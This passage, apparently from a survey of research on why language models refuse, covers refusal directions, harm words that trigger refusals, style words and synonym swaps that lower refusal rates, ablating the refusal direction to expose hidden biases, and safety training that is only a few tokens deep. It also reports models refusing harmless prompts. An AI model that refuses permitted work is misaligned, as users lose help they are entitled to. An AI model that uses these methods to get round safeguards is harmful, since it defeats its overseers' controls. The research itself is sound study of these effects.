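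*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the separation between harm and refusal in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the model's harm direction at every layer (absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10). So a refusal alone does not show that a model represents the request as harmful, although the two are closely linked in some models.

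### Isolating the effect of one word

Arditi and colleagues compared whole prompts, which differ in topic, length and style as well as harm. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) made a tighter comparison in *Which Words a Model Fears*, using 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". The researchers added every word to the end of every prompt and recorded the activations just before the model began its answer.

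For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harm word:

$$D_{pw}=h^{\text{harm}}_{pw}-h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw}$$

Both versions contain the same prompt followed by a stray word, so comparing them cancels out the effect of adding a word and most of the effect of the prompt's own content. The remaining difference is the effect of adding "bomb" instead of "garden".

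This is a *crossed design* because every prompt meets every pair of words. It lets the researchers divide each difference into four parts:

$$D_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that all the harm words and prompts share, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word pair, and $I_{pw}$ belongs to that one combination. The table gives an example with invented numbers, using one number for each difference:

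| | bomb/garden | illegal/compass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The shared part $\mu$ is 3. Prompt 1 adds 1, because its average is 4, and the pair bomb/garden adds 0.5. That predicts 4.5 for "bomb" on prompt 1. The actual value is 5, so the remaining 0.5 is specific to that combination.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the model the researchers used to develop the method, the shared part made up 30% of the total squared size of the differences. The prompt accounted for 32%, the word pair for 15% and the combination of the two for 23%. Most harm words therefore push the activations in a similar direction, but the strength of the push depends heavily on the prompt. "Rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" fitted the shared direction least well and also had the weakest effects on refusal.

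The researchers calculated the direction from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others to check that it applied more widely. The harm word pushed the activations along this direction in 95% of the new combinations. The size of the push had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusal, after adjusting for average differences between prompts and between words.

### How much one added word changed refusals

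In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured refusals directly. They used 130 prompts that their source dataset labelled harmful but that all eight test models had answered at least 20% of the time. They inserted one of 99 harm words that had nothing to do with the request and sampled ten responses per prompt. These are the results with the word at the end:

| Model | Refusal rate without the word | Increase with the word |
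|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | 10 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | 38 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 37 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 46 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 49 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | 18 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | 11 points |

The increases were smaller when the word was placed in the middle of the prompt, ranging from 0 to 21 points. The table compares each prompt with an unaltered version, not with one that ends in a neutral word, so some of the increase could come from adding any word.

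A test on harmless prompts largely rules this out as the main cause. The researchers took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added ten of the words that pushed it hardest towards refusal. The model then refused 26% to 58% of the time, depending on the word. With neutral words, it refused 2% of the time or less, except for one word at 9%.

The model may not have treated the added words as irrelevant. In a separate conversation, Qwen3.5-4B could usually name the word that someone had inserted by accident. But in 98.6% of its refusals of the harmless prompts, it treated the added word as part of the request. If "pornographic" appears after a request for a story, the user may well want a pornographic story. Some of these refusals could therefore rest on reasonable readings of a strange prompt.

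### Scoring 71,583 words

Researchers can also use the shared direction to measure how strongly a word pushes a model towards refusing. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, for a total of about 3.4 million combinations. They scored each word by how far it moved the activations along the direction, averaged over the 48 prompts. Such a large scan was practical because they did not have to sample any responses. When they scored the words separately on each half of the prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

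They call high-scoring words "feared" words and low-scoring words "courage" words. These names can mislead, since the score measures only a distance in the model's activations, not emotion.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predict behaviour. For each model, they chose 40 words not used to find the direction and added them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. On Qwen3.5-4B, words from the bottom 1% of the ranking lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 37. The rank correlation between score and change in refusal was 0.92. For the other seven models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

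These high correlations would be lower for ordinary vocabulary, because the sample heavily over-represented words from the top and bottom 1%. Extreme words are easier to rank than words with nearly equal scores, and most words have nearly equal scores. In Qwen3.5-4B's ranking, the middle 80% lie between −0.43 and +0.15 standard deviations.

The words that matter are only partly the same across models. The other seven models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76. For five of the seven, the model's own ranking predicted its refusals better than Qwen3.5-4B's did. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the word scores for each of these models came from only eight prompts.

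Sixty words were in the top 1% of all eight rankings. Each model's top 1% contains about 716 of the 71,583 words, so these 60 make up roughly 8% of it. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect practically no words to be in the top 1% of all eight. But five of the models are from the Qwen3.5 family and probably share much of their training, so the overlap is weaker evidence of a universal pattern than it would be if all eight had been trained separately.

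### Do the scores measure danger?

There is some evidence that the scores reflect what a model associates with danger. In the ranking from the 48 refused prompts, all 99 harm words from the insertion experiment scored above the 84th percentile, and 52 were in the top 1%.

The words at the top of the ranking fit less well. They are mainly sexual terms, slurs and words for sexual crimes. Words about weapons and hacking rank lower, although bombs are more dangerous than erotic material. In another version of the ranking, "antisemitic" is also among the highest-scoring words, even though people often use it to condemn hatred.

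Developers restrict sexual content and slurs as well as dangerous information, so the scores may reflect what a model has learned to decline. Grammar could also contribute, because adding a sexual adjective to a harmless request can turn it into a request for sexual content, while adding "bomb" often produces no sensible request. To separate these explanations, one could write complete sentences in which the sexual words and the weapon words play the same role.

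Safeguards can also interfere with the analysis of text that describes violence without asking for anything dangerous. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They report that the models' guardrails caused "substantial narrative erasure", meaning the analysis lost parts of the men's accounts.

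A stable association with danger should also produce similar rankings on different prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the same words again on 40 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, and several words moved a long way:

| Word | Percentile on refused prompts | Percentile on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
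| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

The harmless prompts that the model refused already sounded risky, so a word like "hack" may have fitted the context. The ordinary prompts were longer and lacked that context. The ranking from ordinary prompts also predicted refusals less well, with a correlation of 0.55 on the 40 test words, compared with 0.92 for the ranking from refused prompts. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in the ranking from ordinary prompts but did not change refusals.

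Even with the word "kill", the model's activations reflect how a prompt uses the word, not just its presence. "Kill" was the most influential word in both the safe and the unsafe prompts of XSTest, yet the positions of the whole prompts along the direction separated safe from unsafe with an AUC of at least 0.94.

A word's score may partly reflect features other than its meaning. On the ordinary prompts, a word's length, frequency and number of tokens predicted its score with a rank correlation of 0.46. Offensive words may also differ from other words in these features, so the correlation doesn't prove that length or rarity pushes a model towards refusal. Comparing taboo words with harmless words of the same length and frequency would help separate the effect of meaning from the effects of length and frequency.

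The low end of the ranking contains words for a tone or style of writing. Adding ten of them to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse lowered the refusal rate by 30 points compared with adding neutral words. The effect on harmful prompts was smaller but clear. Safety alone cannot explain the difference, because "garden" is as safe as any word for a writing style. A style word may make the model treat the prompt as a creative writing task.

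The researchers had also chosen 24 words that they expected to reassure the model, including words about education, professional work and permission. No group of these words lowered refusals, and words about containment raised them by 7.5 points. Similarly, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they had permission to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the students' other prompts.

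### Replacing a word

Adding a word makes a prompt sound odd, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced words that were already there. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model refused and swapped one influential word for a milder synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Swapping a word with little influence changed the rates by at most 2 points.

This is good evidence that wording matters, but it is difficult to change a word without changing the request. No person checked the edits, but the researchers asked two other models whether the edited prompts still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. On the edits that both accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from changes in meaning.

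The scores were more useful for choosing which word to replace than for predicting how a particular synonym would affect refusal. In a later version of the experiment, the difference in score between the old and new words had almost no correlation with the change in refusal (−0.05 to 0.16). The change in the activations for the whole prompt was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80. Each word's score is an average over 48 prompts, so it can't fully capture the word's effect in a new prompt.

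### Taboo, legality and hazard

If refusals depend more on taboo than on danger, a model might refuse to discuss an illegal drug but answer questions about a serious biological hazard. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) reports preliminary evidence of this in one small model. DeLeeuw built the study over a weekend and compared questions about hazardous biology with questions about psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms". Psilocybin is illegal under US federal law, but it is not a biological weapon, and researchers are studying it as a treatment for depression.

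| Model | Refusals about growing psilocybin mushrooms | Refusals about psilocybin's effects as a drug | Refusals about hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Only Gemma fits the hypothesis, and each psilocybin percentage comes from three or four prompts. If 50% means two refusals out of four, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. A follow-up with 27 prompts about cannabis and psilocybin gave results in the same direction, but DeLeeuw still calls the estimates noisy.

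A more serious problem with the hazard figure for Gemma is that the original prompts described categories of hazardous information instead of asking explicit questions. Gemma gave vague, hedged answers to all of them, which DeLeeuw did not count as refusals. When DeLeeuw wrote explicit prompts, Gemma refused 67 out of 100 about hazardous biology and 16 out of 100 about harmless biology. Gemma's apparent indifference to hazard was therefore at least partly due to the wording of the original prompts.

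Legality doesn't explain the results well either. Psilocybin and cannabis are in the same federal category, but in another comparison the refusal rate was 33% for questions about growing psilocybin (only one refusal in three prompts) and 0% for questions about growing cannabis. DeLeeuw suggests that cannabis may be more familiar and acceptable because many states allow it.

Weidener and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether models refuse more often as hazard increases. They wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. They sent each prompt to 19 models five times. Although every model received the same prompts, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

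Some models did distinguish hazardous prompts from harmless ones well. *Youden's J* measures this as the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate but the highest J, at 0.787, meaning it refused the riskiest prompts nearly 79 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. A general taboo around biology cannot explain that difference.

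A high refusal rate in this test may also come from outside the model. The same safety-policy code appeared on 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models, and Weidener and colleagues attribute these refusals more to Anthropic's interface than to the models' weights. DeLeeuw ran small open models directly, so the two studies measure slightly different things.

### Where the sensitivity to words comes from

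Safety training may teach a model to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful prompts as well as the harmful parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most of the request's words are harmless, including "can you help me" and "create a video", but in training a refusal follows all of them.

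Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to rarely refuse. They trained it to refuse a set of harmful prompts, then removed the harmful part of each prompt and gave the model the rest. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it refused 71%.

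This training was unusually crude. In another part of the study, a version of the same model refused 96% of school maths problems after similar training, so a high refusal rate on the remnants does not prove that the model had learned specific triggers. The refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% as the researchers reworded the remnants to be less similar to the original harmful prompts, which is better evidence that the model had learned such triggers.

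The experiment shows that refusal training can make harmless wording trigger refusals, but it does not show that such training produced the word rankings in Qwen or Llama. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their models before and after safety training, and they say their study does not show that training created the direction or the scores. Some of the pattern could come from general text, where slurs and explicit terms appear in distinctive contexts and often near warnings or complaints.

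Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo 3 suggest that both pretraining and later training could contribute to refusals. The base model already had a direction that separated the prompts its later version would refuse from those it would answer. But this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, about twice the level expected by chance for directions with similar statistical properties, so the final direction came mostly from later training. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content had formed almost completely before that training began.

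OLMo 3 would also be a good model for tracing the word scores, because its developers have published versions from many stages of training. Researchers could add the same words to the same prompts at each stage and measure how the scores shift. If slurs and sexual terms already differed from neutral words in the base model, refusal training may only have connected that difference to a new response, as it seems to have done with unfamiliar names. If the difference appeared only later, it more likely came from the examples of refusals.

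## Biased preferences behind refusals

A refusal hides what the model would otherwise have said. This is especially a problem for fairness tests, which often ask a model to choose between people of different races, religions or nationalities. If the model declines, the tester has to decide whether to count the refusal as a fair answer.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions that invite a stereotype. It refuses 80 and gives the stereotyped answer to 18 of the other 20. Its bias rate is 18% if the tester counts refusals as fair responses and 90% if the tester leaves them out. Neither figure shows how the model would have answered the 80 questions it refused. If it had answered all 100, the share of stereotyped answers could have been anywhere from 18% to 98%.

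Declining to choose is sometimes correct. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" on 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a widely used bias test. Those questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so GPT-4 was right. Later work has cited the 98% as a refusal rate, which wrongly suggests that GPT-4 was avoiding the questions.

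A model can also refuse prompts about one group more often than prompts about another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On a second set, about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

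The researchers then ran these refusals through seven automatic tools for scoring bias, and none of them identified the gap. The tools score one response at a time, so they miss a disparity that appears only when responses are compared. Several rated a polite refusal as clean, which made the group that Llama refused more often look less biased. HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful words, appeared to detect the gap, but only because it lists "can", which matched "I can't". Counting the refusals also required care, because 20 of them contained a curly apostrophe. Searching only for the straight one would have reduced the ratio on the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

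Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside any bias in the answers. This would show whether refusal rates differ between groups, but not how the model would have answered if it hadn't refused.

### Ten groups and one choice

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) looked for biased preferences behind refusals by making refusals rarer. They call a bias *silenced* if a direct question would bring it out but the model refuses to answer. Their benchmark has 4,800 questions, which combine 30 descriptions, 16 social categories and ten wordings. Each question lists ten groups in random order and asks which is most likely to fit the description. The descriptions are split equally between positive ("a strong job candidate"), negative ("a healthcare scammer") and neutral ("a person who drinks water").

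The researchers tested ten open models. To reduce refusals, they removed or subtracted the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They computed this direction ten times from different samples of prompts and applied both methods to each result, so they put every question to 20 altered versions of each model. They counted a question as answered if at least one version named exactly one group.

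The last two columns of the table give one striking example for each altered model, which the researchers picked out themselves.

| Model | Questions answered, unaltered | Questions answered, altered | Example of a choice | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 100% | Likely to repay a loan: millennial | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18% | 99% | Honest patient: non-binary | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 97% | Crime kingpin: Russian | 97% |
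| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 100% | Terrorist: Muslim | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 60% | 99% | Dropped from university: millennial | 95% |
| Gemma 7B | 49% | 99% | Hate-group leader: American | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 27% | 99% | Promotable employee: upper-class | 96% |
| Qwen 14B | 13% | 94% | Prisoner likely to reoffend: liberal | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 100% | Person who sleeps at night: white | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 99% | Genocidal dictator: Vladimir Putin | 97% |

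The percentages of questions answered can overstate how often a model answers, because a question counts as answered if the model answers it even once. A model that answered only 10% of the time would still answer at least once in 20 independent tries with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

Himelstein and colleagues report the choices as deviations from equal shares. With ten groups, an equal share is 10%, so if a model names a group in a share $p$ of its answers, the deviation is

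$$\frac{p-0.1}{0.1}$$

A model that names one group in 180 of 200 answers has $p=0.9$ and a deviation of 800%. The highest possible value is 900%, when the model names the same group every time. The paper's three leading examples are easier to read as shares:

| Description | Group chosen | Deviation | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a prestigious university | Liberal | 360% | 46% |
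| Prisoner likely to reoffend | Black | 460% | 56% |
| Strong job candidate | American | 810% | 91% |

All three come from Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 92% of the questions at least once without any alteration. Asking it the same question several times might have been enough to get an answer, so these are weak examples of a silenced bias.

A high refusal rate is a poor guide to how biased a model's withheld answers would be. Qwen 14B answered the fewest questions before the alteration and showed the most pronounced biases of the ten models after it. For example, it picked "overweight" for most of the negative descriptions. Llama 2 7B had refused nearly as often, but its preferences were mostly mild, and it had the smallest gaps between the most and least chosen groups of the four Llama models.

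All ten models departed significantly from equal shares, but this test is easy to pass. The 200 answers behind a typical figure come from ten wordings and 20 closely related versions of one model, so they are far from independent.

### Revealing a preference or creating one

A model that must choose one of ten groups will name one even if it has almost no preference. Suppose it gives one group a probability of 11% and each of the others slightly less than 10%. The deviation from an even split is 10% if the model samples in proportion to these probabilities, but 900% if it always takes the top option. Shuffling the groups and rewording the question guard against a preference for the first item on the list, but not against a slight preference for one name.

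The neutral descriptions can help show which answers a model gives by default. Qwen2.5 7B chose "white" in 83% of its answers about a person who sleeps at night, which looks more like a default answer than a stereotype about sleep. If a model named Russians in 97% of answers about crime bosses and also in 90% of answers about people who drink water, the crime would account for only seven percentage points. Equal shares are also a strange standard for some categories. Qwen2.5 14B named Putin as the likeliest genocidal dictator and cited Crimea and Syria, and a model that spread its answers evenly over ten politicians would be less informed.

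The other part of the objection is that the altered model is a different system. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, removing the refusal direction also made Llama 3.1 8B worse at moral judgements. The alteration may therefore remove both the refusal and some of what would have restrained a biased choice.

Himelstein and colleagues anticipated this and ran three checks. They first had a language model screen the prompts that produced the refusal direction, and it found no content about social groups. The direction is therefore unlikely to encode opinions about nationalities, for example. But this check does not show what else removing the direction changes.

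For the second check, they took questions that Llama 2 7B had refused and paired them with possible answers, some that the altered model favoured and others that it did not. The unaltered model's activations on these pairs fell into two separate clusters. The researchers take this as a sign that the preference existed before the model was altered. However, the two sets of pairs contain different words, and a model represents "Muslim" and "Buddhist" differently whether or not it prefers one. The clusters were most distinct in the first layer, where a model has done little beyond encoding the words. Repeating the test with groups split at random would show how much separation the words alone produce.

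The third check used BBQ on Llama 3.1 8B. With the "unknown" option available, the alteration barely changed the bias scores. The score for race went from −1.15 to −0.48, and the score for physical appearance went from 15.51 to 15.13. This is some evidence that the alteration does not introduce new biases across the board. But refusals on the ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so the check provides little evidence about cases where the alteration turns many refusals into answers.

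The researchers then removed the "unknown" option. The unaltered model still refused 69% of the time (coincidentally the same figure as before), while the altered model refused only 37% of the time and its biases became more extreme. They conclude that the alteration uncovered biases that refusals had suppressed. But the unaltered model declined most of the questions that revealed the new biases, so it gave few answers to compare them with. The same result would appear if the alteration had created the biases.

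On average, two of the ten refusal directions produced sets of answers that overlapped by 75% or more, whereas two runs of an automated attack that adds text to the prompt led to visibly different preferences. The researchers drew each sample of 128 harmful prompts from the same 256, so two samples shared 64 prompts on average. This overlap made the directions similar and explains some of the agreement between their answers.

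A more direct check would compare the altered versions' choices with the unaltered model's on each question the unaltered model sometimes answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this would cover most of the benchmark, since it answered most questions at least once. Close agreement would make it much more plausible that the altered versions' choices also reflect the original's preferences on the questions it refuses.

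### Word associations

Other researchers leave the model intact and ask something it will not refuse. Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. They gave a model two names or labels and a shuffled list of words, and told it to write one of the two labels after each word. In one test the labels were "girl" and "boy" and the words were school subjects. The score is

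$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b)}-1$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of words that get label $a$ and $N(a,X_a)$ is how many of those fit the stereotype. GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" to seven, five of them in science. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 a perfect match with the stereotype.

Bai and colleagues found consistent bias across eight models for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. Most of the bias matched the stereotype, but for sexual orientation it favoured gay people. They also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. The models refused about 20% of these requests. When they did answer, they tended to disadvantage the same groups as in the word test.

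The strongest results involved the words "black" and "white", which also name colours, and English has associated "black" with bad things for centuries. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by comparing the base model of Llama 3 70B with its safety-trained version. A score of 50% on the word tests means no bias.

| Test | Base model | Safety-trained model |
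|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a stated stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| The same, with the words marked as colours | – | 93.6% |
| The same, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

Safety training made the model reject open stereotypes but strengthened its pairing of "black" with bad things. When names replaced colours, the bias disappeared and even reversed. Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model does not register race in the ambiguous version, so its safeguards are not triggered. Another possible reading is that if the model treats "black" as a colour, the pairing does not reflect a bias against people. But colour cannot fully explain the results of the earlier study, where the models still showed a weaker bias against African and Arab names.

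Newer models still show such associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and others mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", although they showed no bias when asked directly. But the result can depend heavily on how the model runs. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word test to four model families with and without reasoning before the answer:

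| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so Claude's result better isolates the effect of reasoning. Reasoning removed about two thirds of Claude's measured bias. It may have let Claude recognise the stereotype and avoid it, since reasoning did not reduce similar associations between words unrelated to social groups.

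In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used seven question formats to test seven models for stereotyping, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers, who work for the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, conclude that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it is not. Some of their results suggest the opposite. When asked outright to choose between two groups, GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time and picked the stereotyped option whenever it answered. On sentence completions, where the purpose is less obvious, it refused 1.6% of the time, and only 57% of its answers were stereotyped.

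Their comparison of flattering and insulting descriptions is more useful. They had models fill a blank in each description with a caste or race. The models refused 8.7% of insulting caste descriptions and 1.0% of flattering ones. For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models answered, they almost always chose the stereotyped group for both kinds of description. So a model might decline to say which caste is "polluted" but still name Brahmins as "pure and sacred". An outsider can guess the withheld answer from the one the model gives, without altering anything. But the answer may not be a preference. Many people have considered Brahmins pure, and the model may only be reporting their belief.

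Another approach avoids asking about groups. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a model a picture of the user along with an unrelated task, such as writing a story, and compares the results across users. No model, including GPT-5, refused any prompt in a sample of 300.

### Judging people by their dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) also left race out of their prompts. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard American English and measured the probabilities the models assigned to words describing the writer. In one part of the study, every tweet had a translation with the same meaning in the other dialect, so any difference in those probabilities must come from the dialect.

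When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate" and "intelligent", but its top words for writers of African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others.

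These trials are forced choices too, since a tweet isn't a sensible basis for deciding guilt. But the choice was forced in the same way for both dialects, so that alone can't explain the gap between them. This makes the comparison stronger than one with equal shares.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For writers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that human feedback taught the model to conceal its racism. The data fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the feedback covered questions that mention race and its effect did not spread to dialect.

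*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English was mostly small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but it grew when they saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

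In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialects increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. This doesn't fit the idea that safety training suppresses prejudice whenever the subject is mentioned explicitly. Perhaps the name of a dialect is not enough to trigger what the models learned about race in safety training.

### Is refusal a layer over the base model?

Talk of silenced or concealed bias suggests that a base model with its own opinions lies underneath, and that safety training has put a cover on top. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, provide the best evidence for this picture. They had base models and their safety-trained versions read harmful answers token by token, and measured how far their predictions for each next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

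$$D=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the trained and the base model give to each possible token $x$.

This example uses invented numbers and only two options per token. For the first token, the trained model gives a probability of 0.95 to an apology and 0.05 to an answer, while the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.34. Fifty tokens into the answer, the trained model gives 0.6 and 0.4 to two ordinary words, while the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the divergence is about 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma also differ from their base models much more in the first few tokens than later on.

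They also made the base models begin their responses with a stock refusal phrase. This cut the share of harmful requests to which Llama 2's base model gave harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could prevent many harmful responses just by making the opening words more likely.

Later work suggests that this shallowness depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the training order made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a trained model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even though the model keeps writing it.

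Base models also refuse some harmful requests before they are trained for chat. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. For two of the three pairs, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, where removing it nearly eliminated refusals.

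Those two base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, which had spread across the web by the time their developers collected the training text. The developers may also have filtered that text or added synthetic examples. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT's release but still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the direction did not stop them. Refusal training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in the two newer models and changed more in the older one.

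If base models also refuse, and removing the refusal direction stops even those refusals, then the altered models in the silenced-bias benchmark refuse less than both the base models and the safety-trained ones. They are therefore a third kind of system, not the base models as they were before safety training.

Safety training can also change how a model interprets a question, well before it chooses the first word of its answer. Sun and colleagues found that the base version of the smaller Llama 3 8B represented "black" and "white" in the word test as both races and colours, while the safety-trained version represented them mainly as colours. Putting the racial meaning back into the safety-trained model's activations lowered its rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

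### What a hidden disposition could be

A model's dispositions depend on the conditions it is tested under. Llama 3.1 8B picked "Black" in 56% of its answers about reoffending when its refusal direction was weakened and it had ten races to choose from. The claim that the model *really* believes this, and that its refusals conceal the belief, assumes that one set of conditions shows its true view and the others disguise it. None of these experiments establishes that. Nor is either of Claude Opus 4.1's scores on the word test its true disposition: it scores 0.59 without reasoning and 0.18 with it.

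In the discussion below *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of its contributors reports that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests presented as a bare dialogue. It refused all of them when the prompt included a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant. A base model therefore has different dispositions under different prompts, and there is no obvious reason to call any one of them its own.

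Some conditions still matter more than others because they occur in ordinary use. People write to chatbots in African American English, and employers ask models to compare candidates. Biases in those settings are hidden only from tests that count refusals. Hardly any users encounter a model with altered activations, so its choices matter mainly if the same associations also affect the unaltered model's answers. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that they might, for instance when a model infers which group a user belongs to. One could test this by checking whether the groups that an altered model favours for "a strong job candidate" also do better when the unaltered model ranks otherwise identical applications.

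## Telling apart the possible causes of a refusal

All eight cases reason backwards from a refusal or a preference to whatever produced it. Six explanations compete in nearly all of them:

- a learned association in the model's weights
- a keyword in an outer filter
- an explicit developer rule, which puts the subject off limits through a policy, an instruction or a set of training examples
- ignorance, if the model lacks the information
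- chance, if the model would have answered on another try
- judge error, if the model did answer but a person or program labelled the response a refusal

A refusal can come from both a developer's rule and a learned association. If a company trains a model to refuse questions about Taiwan, its rule becomes an association in the weights. The important distinction is whether the developer chose the subject or the model extended refusals to it from another subject. For example, a small Qwen model trained on censored answers about Taiwan extended the censorship to other Chinese subjects.

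The cases differ most in whether researchers had a *ground truth*, meaning a record of the right answer to check against:

| Case | What refused | What researchers inferred | Ground truth | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Outer filter on finished pictures | The hidden list of concepts | A readable copy of the list | Whether CLIP or the pictures caused the Trump blocks |
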